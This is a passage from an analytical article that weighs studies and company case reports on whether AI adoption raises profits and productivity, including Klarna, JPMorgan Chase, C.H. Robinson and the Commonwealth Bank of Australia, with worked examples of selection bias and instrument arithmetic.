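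Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their survey every six months, starting with a round from May to July 2026 that would add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. Any comparison with the first round should use only the original four countries, because adding the new ones could itself change the average. If the expected 1.44% gain came steadily, only about 0.24 percentage points of it would appear in the first six months, too little for most executives to notice or for the survey's five broad answer options to record reliably. By late 2027 the gain should be close to 1%. If nearly nine in ten executives still reported no effect then, that would be strong evidence that they had been too optimistic.

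## What company accounts show

Company accounts don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, but they don't list earnings from AI separately. Researchers need a second source, such as annual reports or a survey, to identify which firms use it. They can then check the accounts to see whether those firms are more profitable or produce more per worker. It is harder to tell whether AI is the reason, because firms that were already stronger tend to adopt it first.

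### Why a plain comparison misleads

Suppose AI has no effect on profit. After 2022, some software companies adopt it, while other software companies and all supermarkets do not. The three groups are the same size.

| | Profit margin in 2022 | Profit margin in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies with AI | 15% | 18% | +3 points |
| Software companies without AI | 14% | 17% | +3 points |
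| Supermarkets without AI | 3% | 3% | 0 |

In 2025 the adopters' margin is 18%, eight points above the 10% average for all other companies, but part of that gap already existed in 2022. Since then the adopters have gained three points and the others an average of 1.5, so comparing the changes gives an estimated AI effect of 1.5 points. Only a comparison with other software companies gives the correct estimate of zero.

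Even comparing companies that use AI with their rivals can be misleading. A software company might appoint a new chief executive who buys AI and closes three loss-making offices in the same year. Its profits would grow faster than its rivals' for reasons that have little to do with AI. And if companies turn to AI because their sales are falling, AI will look harmful even if it isn't.

### Scoring annual reports from 1 to 5

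Yu and colleagues collected the annual reports that 510 S&P 500 companies filed with the American securities regulator for 2016 to 2025. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements in these filings, so they should contain less hype than press releases. The researchers used a program to extract the paragraphs that mentioned AI, machine learning or related terms, then used the language model GPT-5-mini to give each company a score for each year based on those paragraphs.

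| Score | What the annual report describes | Share of companies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current use of AI | 18% |
| 2 or 3 | Exploring AI (2), or using it in specific products or processes (3) | 61% |
| 4 | Routine use, with expected savings or revenue | 10% |
| 5 | AI at the core of the company's strategy and financial performance | 11% |

In 2022, only 5% of companies had scored 4 or 5. Technology firms make up two thirds of the companies that scored 5. In one place, Yu and colleagues give two thirds as the share for scores 4 and 5 combined, but that doesn't fit their other figures. They count 76 technology firms, of which 62%, or about 47, scored 4 or 5. That is less than half of the roughly 105 companies with those scores.

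The scores' industry averages correlate well with the Census Bureau's survey (0.76) and with Ramp's payment data for 2025 (0.87), but the scores are less convincing for single companies. Apple scored 1 in all ten years, though it has long sold phones that use machine learning to recognise faces. Chipotle, the restaurant chain, scored 4 in 2018 and 1 from 2020 to 2024. American Water Works fell from 3 to 1 in 2022 and stayed there. The last two companies may have given up on AI or just stopped writing about it.

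### Higher margins at the top

To link the scores to profit, Yu and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years, allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. They then repeated the comparison allowing for changes in each industry, which is like comparing software companies only with other software companies. The table shows the difference in net profit margin from its level at score 1. Net profit margin is the share of revenue left after all costs, interest and tax. The technology columns combine two published figures.

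| Score | Other firms | Technology firms | Other firms, within industry | Technology firms, within industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.7 points | +2.8 | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 | −2.7 | +2.7 | −1.7 | +1.3 |
| 4 | +2.4 | +4.3 | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| 5 | +12.6 | +5.0 | +15.0 | +2.6 |

Outside technology, margins are lower at the early stages and much higher at score 5. Yu and colleagues call this a J-curve and suggest that companies pay for data systems and disruption before they see any savings. Most companies rent AI rather than build data centres, so the cost would reduce profit immediately instead of appearing as investment. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found no clear link between AI scores and capital spending.

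The evidence for the dip is thin. Among firms outside technology, the only early figure unlikely to be due to chance is the 2.7-point drop. When firms are compared within the same industry, the drop shrinks to 1.7 points, which could be chance. Technology firms show no dip. The 2.7-point drop also seems far too large for a company that has put AI into a few products or processes. At a company with $10 billion in revenue, it would be $270 million a year.

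The rise at score 5 is statistically stronger for firms outside technology, but only 19 of them ever reached that score. A plain comparison, without following firms over time, puts their margins about three points below those of firms at score 1. The estimate ranges from −3 to +12.6 depending on the method, which is a reason to be careful with both numbers. Margins also vary widely in this sample, which includes a year in which one company lost more than eight times its revenue. Yu and colleagues took logarithms of staff numbers and market value to limit the influence of extreme cases, but they could not do the same for margins, because loss-making firms have negative margins and negative numbers have no logarithm.

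Their results on market value have a similar problem. Among companies outside technology, market value relative to assets was about 23% lower at score 5 than at score 1. Yu and colleagues traced much of this gap to Align Technology, which makes dental aligners, and Paycom, which sells payroll software. Both lost value for other reasons while adopting AI. Without them, the gap falls to about 13%. The main results on margins still include both companies.

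For technology firms, the within-industry gain of 2.6 points could easily be zero, because the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +12 points. Yu and colleagues nevertheless call the result significant.

### What the top score measures

The scoring guide creates a link between AI and profit, because a company has to describe AI as central to its financial performance to get a 5. If two insurers put the same tool into the same departments and only one makes money from it, that insurer is more likely to write a report that earns a 5, while the other may stay at 3. Deep adopters will then look more profitable even if the tool fails as often as it works.

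Many of the top scorers also sell AI or the equipment for it. Advanced Micro Devices and Broadcom make chips, and Arista Networks makes the switches that connect computers in data centres. Amphenol, whose score rose from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025, makes connectors and cables. These companies can earn a lot from other firms' spending on AI without using it well themselves, and their profits don't show that their customers gained.

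The results for revenue per employee are less favorable. Yu and colleagues conclude that AI has no significant association with it, but in their figures, revenue per employee outside technology is about 4% lower at scores 2 and 3, a statistically significant difference. At scores 4 and 5, it returns to roughly its starting level.

The results on margins and revenue are hard to reconcile. A typical company in the sample has revenue of about $560,000 per employee. If deep adoption adds 12.6 points to its margin and leaves that revenue unchanged, its annual profit must rise by about $70,000 per employee. Making the same sales with fewer staff can't explain the increase, because revenue per employee would have risen too. The extra profit would have to come from cuts to other costs, such as materials or contractors, or from something unrelated to AI, such as a lower tax bill or the sale of a division.

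Yu and colleagues say repeatedly that they are not making causal claims. They also linked each year's results to the previous year's AI score, so that the profits being measured couldn't have paid for the AI. They acknowledge that this still doesn't establish that AI caused the results, because a company may adopt AI when it expects a good year ahead.

### A very large loss at American banks

Banks are a useful place to look for early costs because regulators collect detailed accounts from them every quarter. In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) matched those accounts to the filings of 809 American financial institutions for 2018 to 2025. The paper used two methods to study return on equity, which is a bank's profit divided by the value of its shareholders' stake, and they gave opposite answers. In one, banks that mentioned AI had a return on equity 0.42 percentage points higher, while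 in the other, adopting generative AI cut it by 4.28 percentage points.

Kikuchi attributes the higher return to strong banks adopting AI first, and the negative result to the money they then lose while installing it. But the model with the positive result compares each bank with itself, which should remove any permanent advantage. The results could have opposite signs just because at least one of the methods isn't working.

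The negative estimate comes from synthetic difference-in-differences, a method that, in outline, compares the adopters with a mix of banks that didn't adopt. Suppose an adopter earned 10%, 11% and 12% in the three years before ChatGPT. Bank A earned 8%, 9% and 10%, and Bank B earned 12%, 13% and 14%. An equal mix of A and B matches the adopter in every year. If the mix earns 12% in the following year and the adopter earns 9%, the estimated effect of AI is −3 percentage points.

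This method is a sensible way to deal with selection when there are many banks, but Kikuchi had few. Only 126 of the 809 institutions had complete data, and the 428 basis points come from comparing ten adopters with 36 other banks. The adopters first mentioned AI in 2023, the year Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and high interest rates squeezed many regional banks. If two or three of the ten had a bad 2023 because of interest rates, their poor results could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

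### Could AI cost a bank that much?

The average return on equity in Kikuchi's data is 10.8%, so a fall of 4.28 points would cut a typical bank's profit by about 40%. The median bank has $5.8 billion in assets and, at the average return on assets, earns about $70 million a year. Kikuchi's estimate for return on assets implies a fall of about $27 million in that profit. That amount would pay for Copilot licences for roughly 74,000 people, many times the staff of a bank that size. Even with generous spending on consultants, data work and training, an ordinary bank seems very unlikely to have spent that much on generative AI in 2023.

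The filings are also a poor guide to which banks had adopted generative AI. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter if its filing contains any one of a list of terms, which includes "digital transformation", "robo-advisor" and "algorithmic trading" as well as "ChatGPT". A bank could therefore count because it warned shareholders that criminals might use ChatGPT, or because its filing named a director called Claude, which is also a listed term. Kikuchi reports similar results after leaving out mentions in standard risk warnings, but this still doesn't separate banks that use AI from those that plan to.

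The timing also counts against adoption as the cause of the loss. If it were the cause, the adopters should have matched the other banks beforehand and fallen behind afterwards. Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter results show their return on equity already 3.1 points down in the quarter before they first mentioned AI, and improving in the quarter when they did. Kikuchi thinks the banks were paying for preparations, but it is at least as likely that banks in trouble start telling shareholders about new technology.

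The paper also has more basic problems. Kikuchi had return on equity for 13,777 bank-quarters, but the paper reports 24,270 observations for the model with the positive result. It reports the same number for large banks, small banks and all banks combined. Kikuchi had also predicted that large banks would lose more because their old systems were complicated. When small banks lost more, 5.17 points against 1.29, Kikuchi attributed the difference to economies of scale. The 428-basis-point figure shouldn't carry much weight in any argument about AI, including the argument that early losses are a good sign.

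### A 4% productivity gain in Europe

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues find that adopting AI raises output per worker at EU firms by about 4%. The researchers, from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, matched a survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 American ones to the firms' accounts. The sample excluded banks and other financial firms. Among EU firms with more than 250 employees, 45% used AI, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49.

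To deal with selection, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each EU firm to American firms in the same sector with similar size, investment, innovation, management and finances. They used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI to predict whether the EU firm would adopt it too. A new boss at a Belgian furniture maker, for example, may buy AI and cut costs in the same year, but that doesn't affect how many American furniture makers buy AI.

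Economists call this kind of outside influence an instrument. It is meant to do the job of a lottery, and the arithmetic is the same as for a trial in which only some people use the licence they are offered. Suppose that EU firms whose American counterparts use more AI are ten percentage points more likely to adopt it, and that they produce 0.4% more per worker. If AI is the only reason for the difference, its effect on the firms that adopted because of this influence is

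0.4% ÷ 10% = 4%

The division also magnifies mistakes. If something other than AI adds another 0.4% to those firms' productivity, the estimate doubles to 8%. For example, demand for a type of medical device might rise in both America and Europe, giving American makers more money for AI and raising European makers' sales per worker. Aldasoro and colleagues control for differences between sectors, countries and years, which removes the most obvious cases but not a boom in one part of a sector. The American sample is also small. If the 800 firms were split evenly into 80 groups by sector and size, each group would have ten firms, and one more adopter would raise a group's adoption rate by ten percentage points.

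Even if the 4% is right, it isn't all extra profit. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, and the extra equipment and software cost money. Workers at these firms also earned higher wages, while employment didn't change in the short run. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms. The paper recommends investing in software, data and training alongside AI.

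The estimate is far above the average gain of 0.29% that executives reported in the four-country survey. That average would be about 0.4% among firms that use AI if the other firms gained nothing. The extra equipment may explain part of the gap, since executives asked about AI probably would not include gains from a new warehouse system. The European survey also asked about "big data analytics and AI", so a firm that analysed its sales records with ordinary statistical software might count as an adopter.

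### Losses first in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of the J-curve inside firms. It links factories' answers to a survey about AI, run with the Census Bureau, to official data on their output, staff and costs. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2021 survey was compulsory and covered about 28,500 plants, 22.8% of which used at least some AI. The average plant had about 170 employees, so these are much more ordinary businesses than those in the S&P 500.

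The AI was older too, and none of it was a large language model. It included self-driving carts, machine vision that spots faulty products, and software that predicts sales or machine breakdowns.

Factories that used more AI were less productive at first, and their profits were also lower. An increase of one standard deviation in the index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP), after accounting for differences in size, management and other digital technology.

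One of the paper's examples shows how AI could cause such a loss. Suppose a factory puts an AI system in charge of finding better settings for a production line that already runs well. The system has to try new settings, and many of them will be worse, so the line produces less while the system learns. The factory may also keep its old line running as a backup, or hold more half-finished goods in case the new process stops.

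McElheran and colleagues found several of these costs in the data. Factories with AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and, in the short run, employed fewer people. These factories therefore seem to have actually lost output, and better statistics on intangible capital would not remove that loss.

Older plants lost the most. Many had dropped management routines that used to serve them well, such as regular reviews of production targets and the causes of faults, and this accounts for about half of their loss. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play", particularly for established firms. The finding suggests that managers would do better to keep the old routines until they have evidence that the new system can replace them.

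McElheran and colleagues also used an instrument based on whether a lack of AI expertise had stood in a plant's way, which raised the estimated productivity loss from 1.33% to about 44%. They interpret this as the effect on plants whose decision hinged on having that expertise, not on typical adopters. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. A plant that loses 44% turns the materials and labour for $10 million of goods into $5.6 million of goods, and few could survive that for long. A slightly flawed instrument can produce an estimate this large. If it changes adoption by only five percentage points, and productivity differs by 2.2% for some other reason, dividing 2.2% by 0.05 gives 44%. Such a difference could arise if, for instance, better-run plants are more likely to notice that they lack AI expertise.

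### The later gains, and the plants that closed

Factories that used AI early did better over a longer period. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%.

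These gains cover only businesses that survived. Suppose ten plants adopt AI, each producing $10 million a year. Two close, and the other eight grow to $11 million each. A study of the survivors would show 10% growth, even though the ten plants' combined output fell from $100 million to $88 million. Plants without AI close too, so the survivors' growth may still be a fair sign of success, but judging that requires the closure rates of both groups.

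McElheran and colleagues don't know what year each plant adopted AI, so they can't say how long the losses last. They have also become more careful about their claims. An earlier abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, on the Census Bureau's website, describes "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the December 2025 abstract doesn't use that phrase.

Large listed companies may find it easier to start using AI. Babina and colleagues followed about 2,000 firms from 2010 to 2018, and those that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, staff and stock market value, according to the Belfer Center's *The AI Value Levers*. The growth seemed to come from new products rather than lower costs. These firms could probably wait longer for results, and many had the data and specialists that a small factory lacks. Those that invested more may also have done so because they were already growing.

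### Which "AI" the studies measure

| Study | Years | What counts as AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 2016–2025 | AI of any kind, as annual reports describe it | Margins 12.6 points higher at score 5 outside technology, 5.0 points in technology |
| Kikuchi | 2018–2025 | Any listed term in a bank's filings, from "ChatGPT" to "digital transformation" | Return on equity 4.28 points lower |
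| Aldasoro and colleagues | Published in 2026 | Big data analytics and AI | Labour productivity 4% higher |
| McElheran and colleagues | Surveys for 2017 and 2021 | Predictive AI, machine vision and similar tools | TFP 1.33% lower at first, faster growth later |
| Babina and colleagues | 2010–2018 | Investment in AI before ChatGPT | Faster growth in sales, staff and market value |

Of the five studies, only Kikuchi's focuses on generative AI, and it is the weakest. A factory that installs machine vision has to fit cameras, change the production line and perhaps buy robots, whereas an office can start using a chatbot within hours. The early losses from generative AI could therefore be much smaller than those in the factories, at least until a company tries to redesign its work around the technology.

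### How selection can look like a J-curve

There is good evidence of selection, meaning that highly valued companies seem to have been the ones that adopted AI. In a simple comparison of S&P 500 companies outside technology, those at score 5 have market values about 48% higher, relative to their assets, than those at score 1. When Yu and colleagues compared companies with themselves over time, that advantage disappeared and the estimate turned negative. They also interpret this as selection.

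Selection can produce a J-curve even when AI brings no benefit. Suppose 100 companies try a useless tool, and the trial costs each of them 1% of revenue. Twenty have a good year for other reasons, which adds six points to their margins. They can afford to expand the tool across the business, and they describe it in their annual reports. The other 80 keep it in a pilot. A chart of profit margin against AI use would show the pilot companies one point below normal and the companies that expanded the tool five points above.

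The S&P 500 results could have arisen in this way, because their J-curve is based on a company's level of adoption rather than the years since it adopted. They don't show that a company at score 3 would earn more by moving to score 5. It may be at 3 because its managers saw no profit in going further.

The factory results are harder to explain by selection alone. McElheran and colleagues found that adopters did worse at first, though one would expect stronger firms to do better, and that some of the disruption showed up in inventories and staffing. This is decent evidence that industrial AI hurt performance at first. The evidence that AI caused the later growth is weaker, since the plants that adopted early and survived may have been better run all along.

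The European gain doesn't necessarily contradict the early losses, because Aldasoro and colleagues measured labour productivity, while McElheran and colleagues' 1.33% figure is for TFP. Suppose a firm's TFP falls by 1% while it learns to use AI, and it also increases its equipment per hour worked by 15%. If capital's share of income is one third, the equipment adds about 5% to labour productivity, for a net rise of about 4%. The firm's accounts would show more output per worker even though it was using its resources less efficiently, and whether its profit rose would depend on what it paid for the equipment.

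Both explanations have support, but the evidence for selection is stronger. Researchers have found selection wherever they could check for it. The J-curve has reasonable support in factories that used older AI, mostly for the dip, but very little so far for generative AI. Yu and colleagues' scores could help researchers test it there, because most S&P 500 companies were still at 2 or 3 in 2025. Researchers could follow all of them for several years, including those that later drop back to 1, and compare them with companies in the same industry that started with similar margins. They would need a measure of AI use that doesn't include profit.

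## Companies that have published their results

Klarna, JPMorgan Chase, C.H. Robinson and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia have all published figures on what AI did for them, and outsiders can compare most of those claims with the companies' accounts. Four cases are too few to establish a success rate. These four are also an especially poor sample, because they are well known for
having announced something striking or having had to take it back, while companies that save modest sums with a chatbot seldom publicize it.

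### Klarna

Klarna is a payments company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In early 2024 it launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models. A month later, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. By November 2025 Klarna claimed that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to the customer service publication CXM (2025).

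Klarna's $40 million is about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents, so the company may have multiplied the number of agents by the yearly cost of each. The number of agents is also an estimate, and it is too high if the assistant got the easier questions, because people would have answered those faster than average too. Klarna had no comparison group like the one in the customer support experiment, where agents got access at different times.

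A company's accounts have no line for costs it avoided. The closest line in Klarna's is customer service and operations. Fintech Takes, a newsletter that went through the company's prospectus, found that this cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The $37 million fall in 2024 is close to Klarna's forecast of $40 million, but the cost had fallen by even more the year before, without the assistant. How much the assistant saved depends on what would have happened in 2024 otherwise:

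| Assumption about 2024 without the assistant | Cost without it | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cost grows with revenue, by 23% | $295 million | $92 million |
| Cost stays at its 2023 level | $240 million | $37 million |
| Cost falls by another $47 million, as in 2023 | $193 million | −$10 million |

The first assumption is probably too optimistic, since customers who spend more don't necessarily ask more questions. The last may be too pessimistic, because companies tend to make the easiest cuts first. Both zero and Klarna's $40 million are well within the range.

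Since 2024, Klarna's spending on customer service and operations has stopped falling. It was $112 million in the first half of 2026, up from $102 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Revenue grew much faster, so the cost fell from 6.7% of revenue to 5.5%. That fall is not good evidence of a gain from AI, because the cost per customer rose. In the second quarter, the total cost rose by 14% and the number of active customers by 8%, so each customer cost about 5% more to serve (Klarna results announcement, 2026).

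Some of that may be the cost of better service. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, and the number of agents whose work it said the assistant did kept rising. Press accounts of Klarna "abandoning" AI would therefore be misleading, as would the claim that AI had replaced its customer service staff.

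Klarna also credits AI with broader changes between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, when revenue rose by 104%, operating expenses fell by 8% and the number of employees fell by 49%. Revenue per employee reached $1.24 million, 3.6 times its 2022 level. About half of that increase comes from higher revenue, which depends on how many people borrow and shop through Klarna.

The fall in staff has little to do with the 700 agents. Klarna outsources its customer service (Fortune, 2024), so most of the people whose work the assistant took over would have been on another company's payroll. AI may have helped Klarna manage with fewer marketers and engineers, but Klarna also sold its online checkout business in 2024, and any staff who left with it would count towards the 49%.

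Klarna's profit has moved up and down since the launch. The company lost $244 million in 2023, made $21 million in 2024 and lost $273 million in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Annual Income Statements for Klarna Group*. The 2024 profit depended on a $171 million gain from selling the checkout business. For 2025, Klarna also reported an "adjusted operating profit" of $65 million, which leaves out stock pay and some other costs.

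Klarna made an operating profit of $44 million in the first half of 2026, after a loss of $136 million a year earlier. However, $126 million of that $180 million improvement was a gain from selling customers' loans to investors, which Klarna hadn't done the year before. That gain didn't come from a chatbot, but subtracting all of it would understate the improvement in the rest of the business, since a company that sells a loan gives up the interest on it.

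Klarna (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $1.01 billion and a net loss of $65 million. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $55 million, compared with $246 million in the same months of 2025 (Klarna, 2025). Bad loans affect these results far more than customer service does. Klarna's provision for them fell from 0.72% of customers' purchases to 0.56%, which was worth about $58 million in the third quarter alone, nearly as much as the assistant's whole claimed saving. A change in how Klarna accounts for some loans probably produced part of that fall. The assistant may well be saving Klarna tens of millions of dollars, but the smaller net loss is poor evidence of that.

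### JPMorgan Chase

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has its own chatbot, which 150,000 of its staff use every week. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, said in February 2026 that these employees report saving four hours a day, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears*.

That figure is hard to believe. If 150,000 people each saved half of an eight-hour day, they would save the working time of 75,000 full-time employees, nearly a quarter of the bank's staff. Perhaps Dimon meant four hours a week, which would be equivalent to about 15,000 jobs and is closer to what other surveys have found. Even then, the figure would only be the employees' own estimate.

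In a television interview in October 2025, Dimon said that the bank spends about $2 billion a year on AI and gets about the same amount in benefit. Taken literally, that is a return on investment of zero, though Dimon meant it as good news and expected the benefit to grow. In February he said that both the bank's investment in AI and the payoff were hard to measure.

The bank's whole technology budget, $19.8 billion for 2026, is the wrong figure to set against the $2 billion because it also pays for things like payment systems and cash machines. But some of that other spending supports AI. According to Quartr's *JPMorganChase (JPM) Investor Day 2026 summary*, the bank is shifting its technology spending towards modernising its applications and data, partly to make AI possible. If the bank counted a twentieth of the remaining $18 billion or so as a cost of AI, the break-even would become a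 loss of about $900 million a year. That money may also pay off in other ways, so there is no obviously correct share to count.

Much of the benefit comes from older technology. Nguyen and Saini (2026) report that Jeremy Barnum, the finance chief, told investors that "machine learning and analytical AI" had been raising revenue. Banks used these systems long before ChatGPT, for example to predict which customers would repay a loan. Generative AI is a growing share of the bank's AI use, according to EMARKETER's *Dimon frames AI as a core strategic priority for JPMorgan*, but its share of the benefit may be quite different.

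In Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase's IT, AI bets*, Marianne Lake, who runs the consumer bank, says the cost of handling service calls fell by nearly 30% per account and processing costs by 15%. She says AI contributed, but that a lot of the improvement was "good old-fashioned process automation and organizational efficiency".

Constellation's article also reports that the bank credited AI tools with keeping the cost of fraud flat while attacks by fraudsters grew by 12% a year. At that rate attacks double in about six years, so a flat cost could be a large success, but the accounts show only that the cost didn't change.

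Banks usually measure their costs with the efficiency ratio, which is expenses divided by revenue, so lower is better. In 2025 JPMorgan had expenses of $96 billion and revenue of $186 billion, a ratio of about 52%, which is slightly worse than the 2024 ratio of about 51%. This is weak evidence against AI, because a $2 billion benefit would lower the ratio by only about one percentage point, and $2 billion of spending on AI would cancel that out. Changes in interest rates and trading income can easily move a bank's revenue by more than $2 billion.

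JPMorgan planned to raise its expenses by $9 billion in 2026, to $105 billion, with about a quarter of the increase going to technology and related investments. Revenue would have to reach about $203 billion to keep the ratio of expenses to revenue unchanged. The bank can afford this, having made $57 billion in net income in 2025, but it was already very profitable before it introduced a chatbot.

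### C.H. Robinson

C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, finds trucks for companies with goods to move and keeps the difference between what the customer pays and what the trucker charges. Staff used to read customers' requests, look up prices and type in orders by hand. The company now uses AI to automate work at every stage from the quote to the final payment, according to Inside Logistics.

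Its main claim is that shipments per person per day in its North American trucking business rose by 40% between the end of 2022 and the autumn of 2025, as FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s AI strategy boosts 2026 financial forecast* reports. This is a better measure than hours saved, because it divides the work the company actually did by the number of people who did it. A 40% rise means each shipment takes about 29% less staff time. But shipments, like pull requests, vary in difficulty, and a broker can raise the number per person by taking on simpler ones.

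In C.H. Robinson's case the gain also reached the accounts. In the third quarter of 2025, operating profit rose by 22.6% to $220.8 million. The adjusted operating margin rose by 6.8 percentage points to 31.3%. That margin is a share of what the company has left after paying truckers, so it is much higher than a share of revenue would be. Working backwards from these figures gives a rough picture of where the extra profit came from:

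| | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after paying truckers and other carriers | $735 million | $705 million | −4% |
| Cost of running the business | $555 million | $485 million | −13% |
| Operating profit | $180 million | $221 million | +23% |

The company's revenue fell, but its profit rose because running costs fell by about $70 million. This is consistent with automation paying off, though unusual costs in 2024 exaggerate the improvement. Reported earnings per share rose by 67.5%, but by only 9.4% when the company excluded one-off items from both years. Some of the $70 million reduction would therefore have happened without AI.

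The freight market was in what C.H. Robinson (2025) calls a prolonged recession, so a general boom can't explain the result. The company reports that its North American trucking volume grew by about 3% over the year, while the Cass Freight Index, a measure of goods shipped, fell by 7.2%. If the two figures are roughly comparable, the company was taking customers from rivals. That advantage may shrink as other brokers automate their own quotes.

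The weak market also makes the 40% look better than it is. The pandemic's freight boom was over by the end of 2022, and C.H. Robinson probably had more staff than it needed. Any broker in that position could have raised shipments per person by cutting jobs.

C.H. Robinson also changed how it managed its work at the same time. Its annual report (C.H. Robinson, 2026) describes an operating model based on "Lean", a method from manufacturing for finding and removing wasted effort, and calls the company's use of AI "Lean AI". The results may have come from redesigning and automating the work together, as advocates of redesign recommend, or the redesign might have achieved most of them with ordinary software. The company's figures can't separate the effect of the redesign from that of AI, because it never used either alone.

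Of the four companies, C.H. Robinson has the strongest case that technology lowered its costs. It raised its target for 2026 operating profit to between $965 million and $1.04 billion, which is 9% to 18% more than the $883 million it would earn in four quarters like the third quarter of 2025. The full-year accounts, due in early 2027, will be a better test than a single quarter, unless the freight market recovers enough to raise profits by itself.

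### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. It planned to cut 90 jobs in all, according to Campbell (2025) in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Staff disagreed, telling their union that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal for refusing to be open about call volumes. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant, according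 to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

Both sides could have been telling the truth about the calls. Suppose staff were answering 50,000 calls a week, and demand then rose by 5,000. If the bot handled 2,000 of those, it would have saved staff 2,000 calls a week, as the bank claimed, but they would still have had 53,000 to answer, 3,000 more than before. The bank's mistake would have been to assume that the bot had freed up staff, when it had only limited the increase in their work.

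The bank's own figure also looks too small to justify the cuts. Spread over 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine each a day. To fill a 38-hour week, each call would have to take 51 minutes. But the bank was using AI to automate "simple queries", a spokesman told Cyber Daily (*CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*, 2025). If such a call takes ten minutes, and staff spend half their time on calls, 2,000 calls a week is enough work for about 18 people. Anyone with the call and job figures could have questioned the cuts in July. The bot may also have shortened other calls, or the bank may have had other reasons to want fewer staff.

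The reversal shows that the bank couldn't defend its estimate of how many people the voice bot replaced, but not that the bot failed. The bank's later results can't show whether it did, because the saving would be too small to see in them. If each job cost A$100,000 a year, cutting all 45 would save A$4.5 million a year. The bank had just reported an annual profit of A$10.25 billion, according to 9News' *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Decision to Cut Call Centre Jobs for AI Chatbot* (2025), so the saving would have been about 0.04% of profit.

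### Gross savings and convenient explanations

Klarna's $60 million appears to be a gross saving, before the cost of running the assistant and fixing its mistakes. The company's spending on technology and product development rose by $24 million in the first half of 2026, to $259 million. Outsiders can't tell how much of that relates to customer service. If the $60 million were a yearly figure and the assistant cost $20 million a year to run, that cost would cancel a third of the saving.

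Job cuts alone don't show that AI works. Companies also cut jobs when sales fall or when they have hired too many people, and AI is a more flattering explanation to give investors than a mistake in forecasting demand. Klarna had a particular reason to credit AI, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025. Its account may still be true, but a cut credited to AI needs some evidence that the software now does the work, especially as far fewer of McKinsey's respondents reported AI-related workforce cuts than had expected them.

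Unions can have the opposite bias. If a bank moves calls to a cheaper country in the same month that it launches a bot, staff may blame the bot. The Finance Sector Union has been collecting members' reports of both offshoring and automation, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, but you would need the bank's own records to tell which of the two led to a particular person losing their job.

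### How to check a claimed saving

Most of these questions need only the announcement, the accounts and a calculator:

1. When did the company start using the tool, and what was the cost doing before that? Klarna's customer service costs were already falling.
2. How much of the gain comes from generative AI, rather than older machine learning or ordinary automation?
3. Did a bill go down, or does the company say it would otherwise have gone up? If the latter, try two or three other assumptions about what would have happened and see whether the saving survives.
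4. Has the company subtracted the cost of the AI, including data work and checking?
5. Does the claim make sense per person or per call? Four hours a day for 150,000 people doesn't, and neither do 45 jobs for 2,000 simple calls.
6. Where did the work go? It may have moved to contractors, to colleagues on overtime, or to customers who gave up.
7. Which line of the accounts should have changed, and did it, once one-off gains and losses are left out?
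8. Does the company still make the same claim a year later?

A company could answer nearly all of these doubts with one small table. For a call centre, the table would show the number of problems resolved, the total cost of resolving them (including AI and contractors) and the share of customers who had to contact it again, for the two years before the launch and every year since. A fall in the cost per resolved problem would still need an explanation, but it would be much harder to dismiss than a claim that AI does the work of 700 agents.

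## What national productivity figures show

Savings like those at Klarna and C.H. Robinson could be real but too small or too rare to affect the whole economy. National statistics cover all firms, including those that never announce anything. American output per hour has grown faster since about 2022 than it did in the 2010s. AI probably accounts for only a small part of that speedup so far, though optimists often cite it as proof that AI is paying off.

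### The latest quarter

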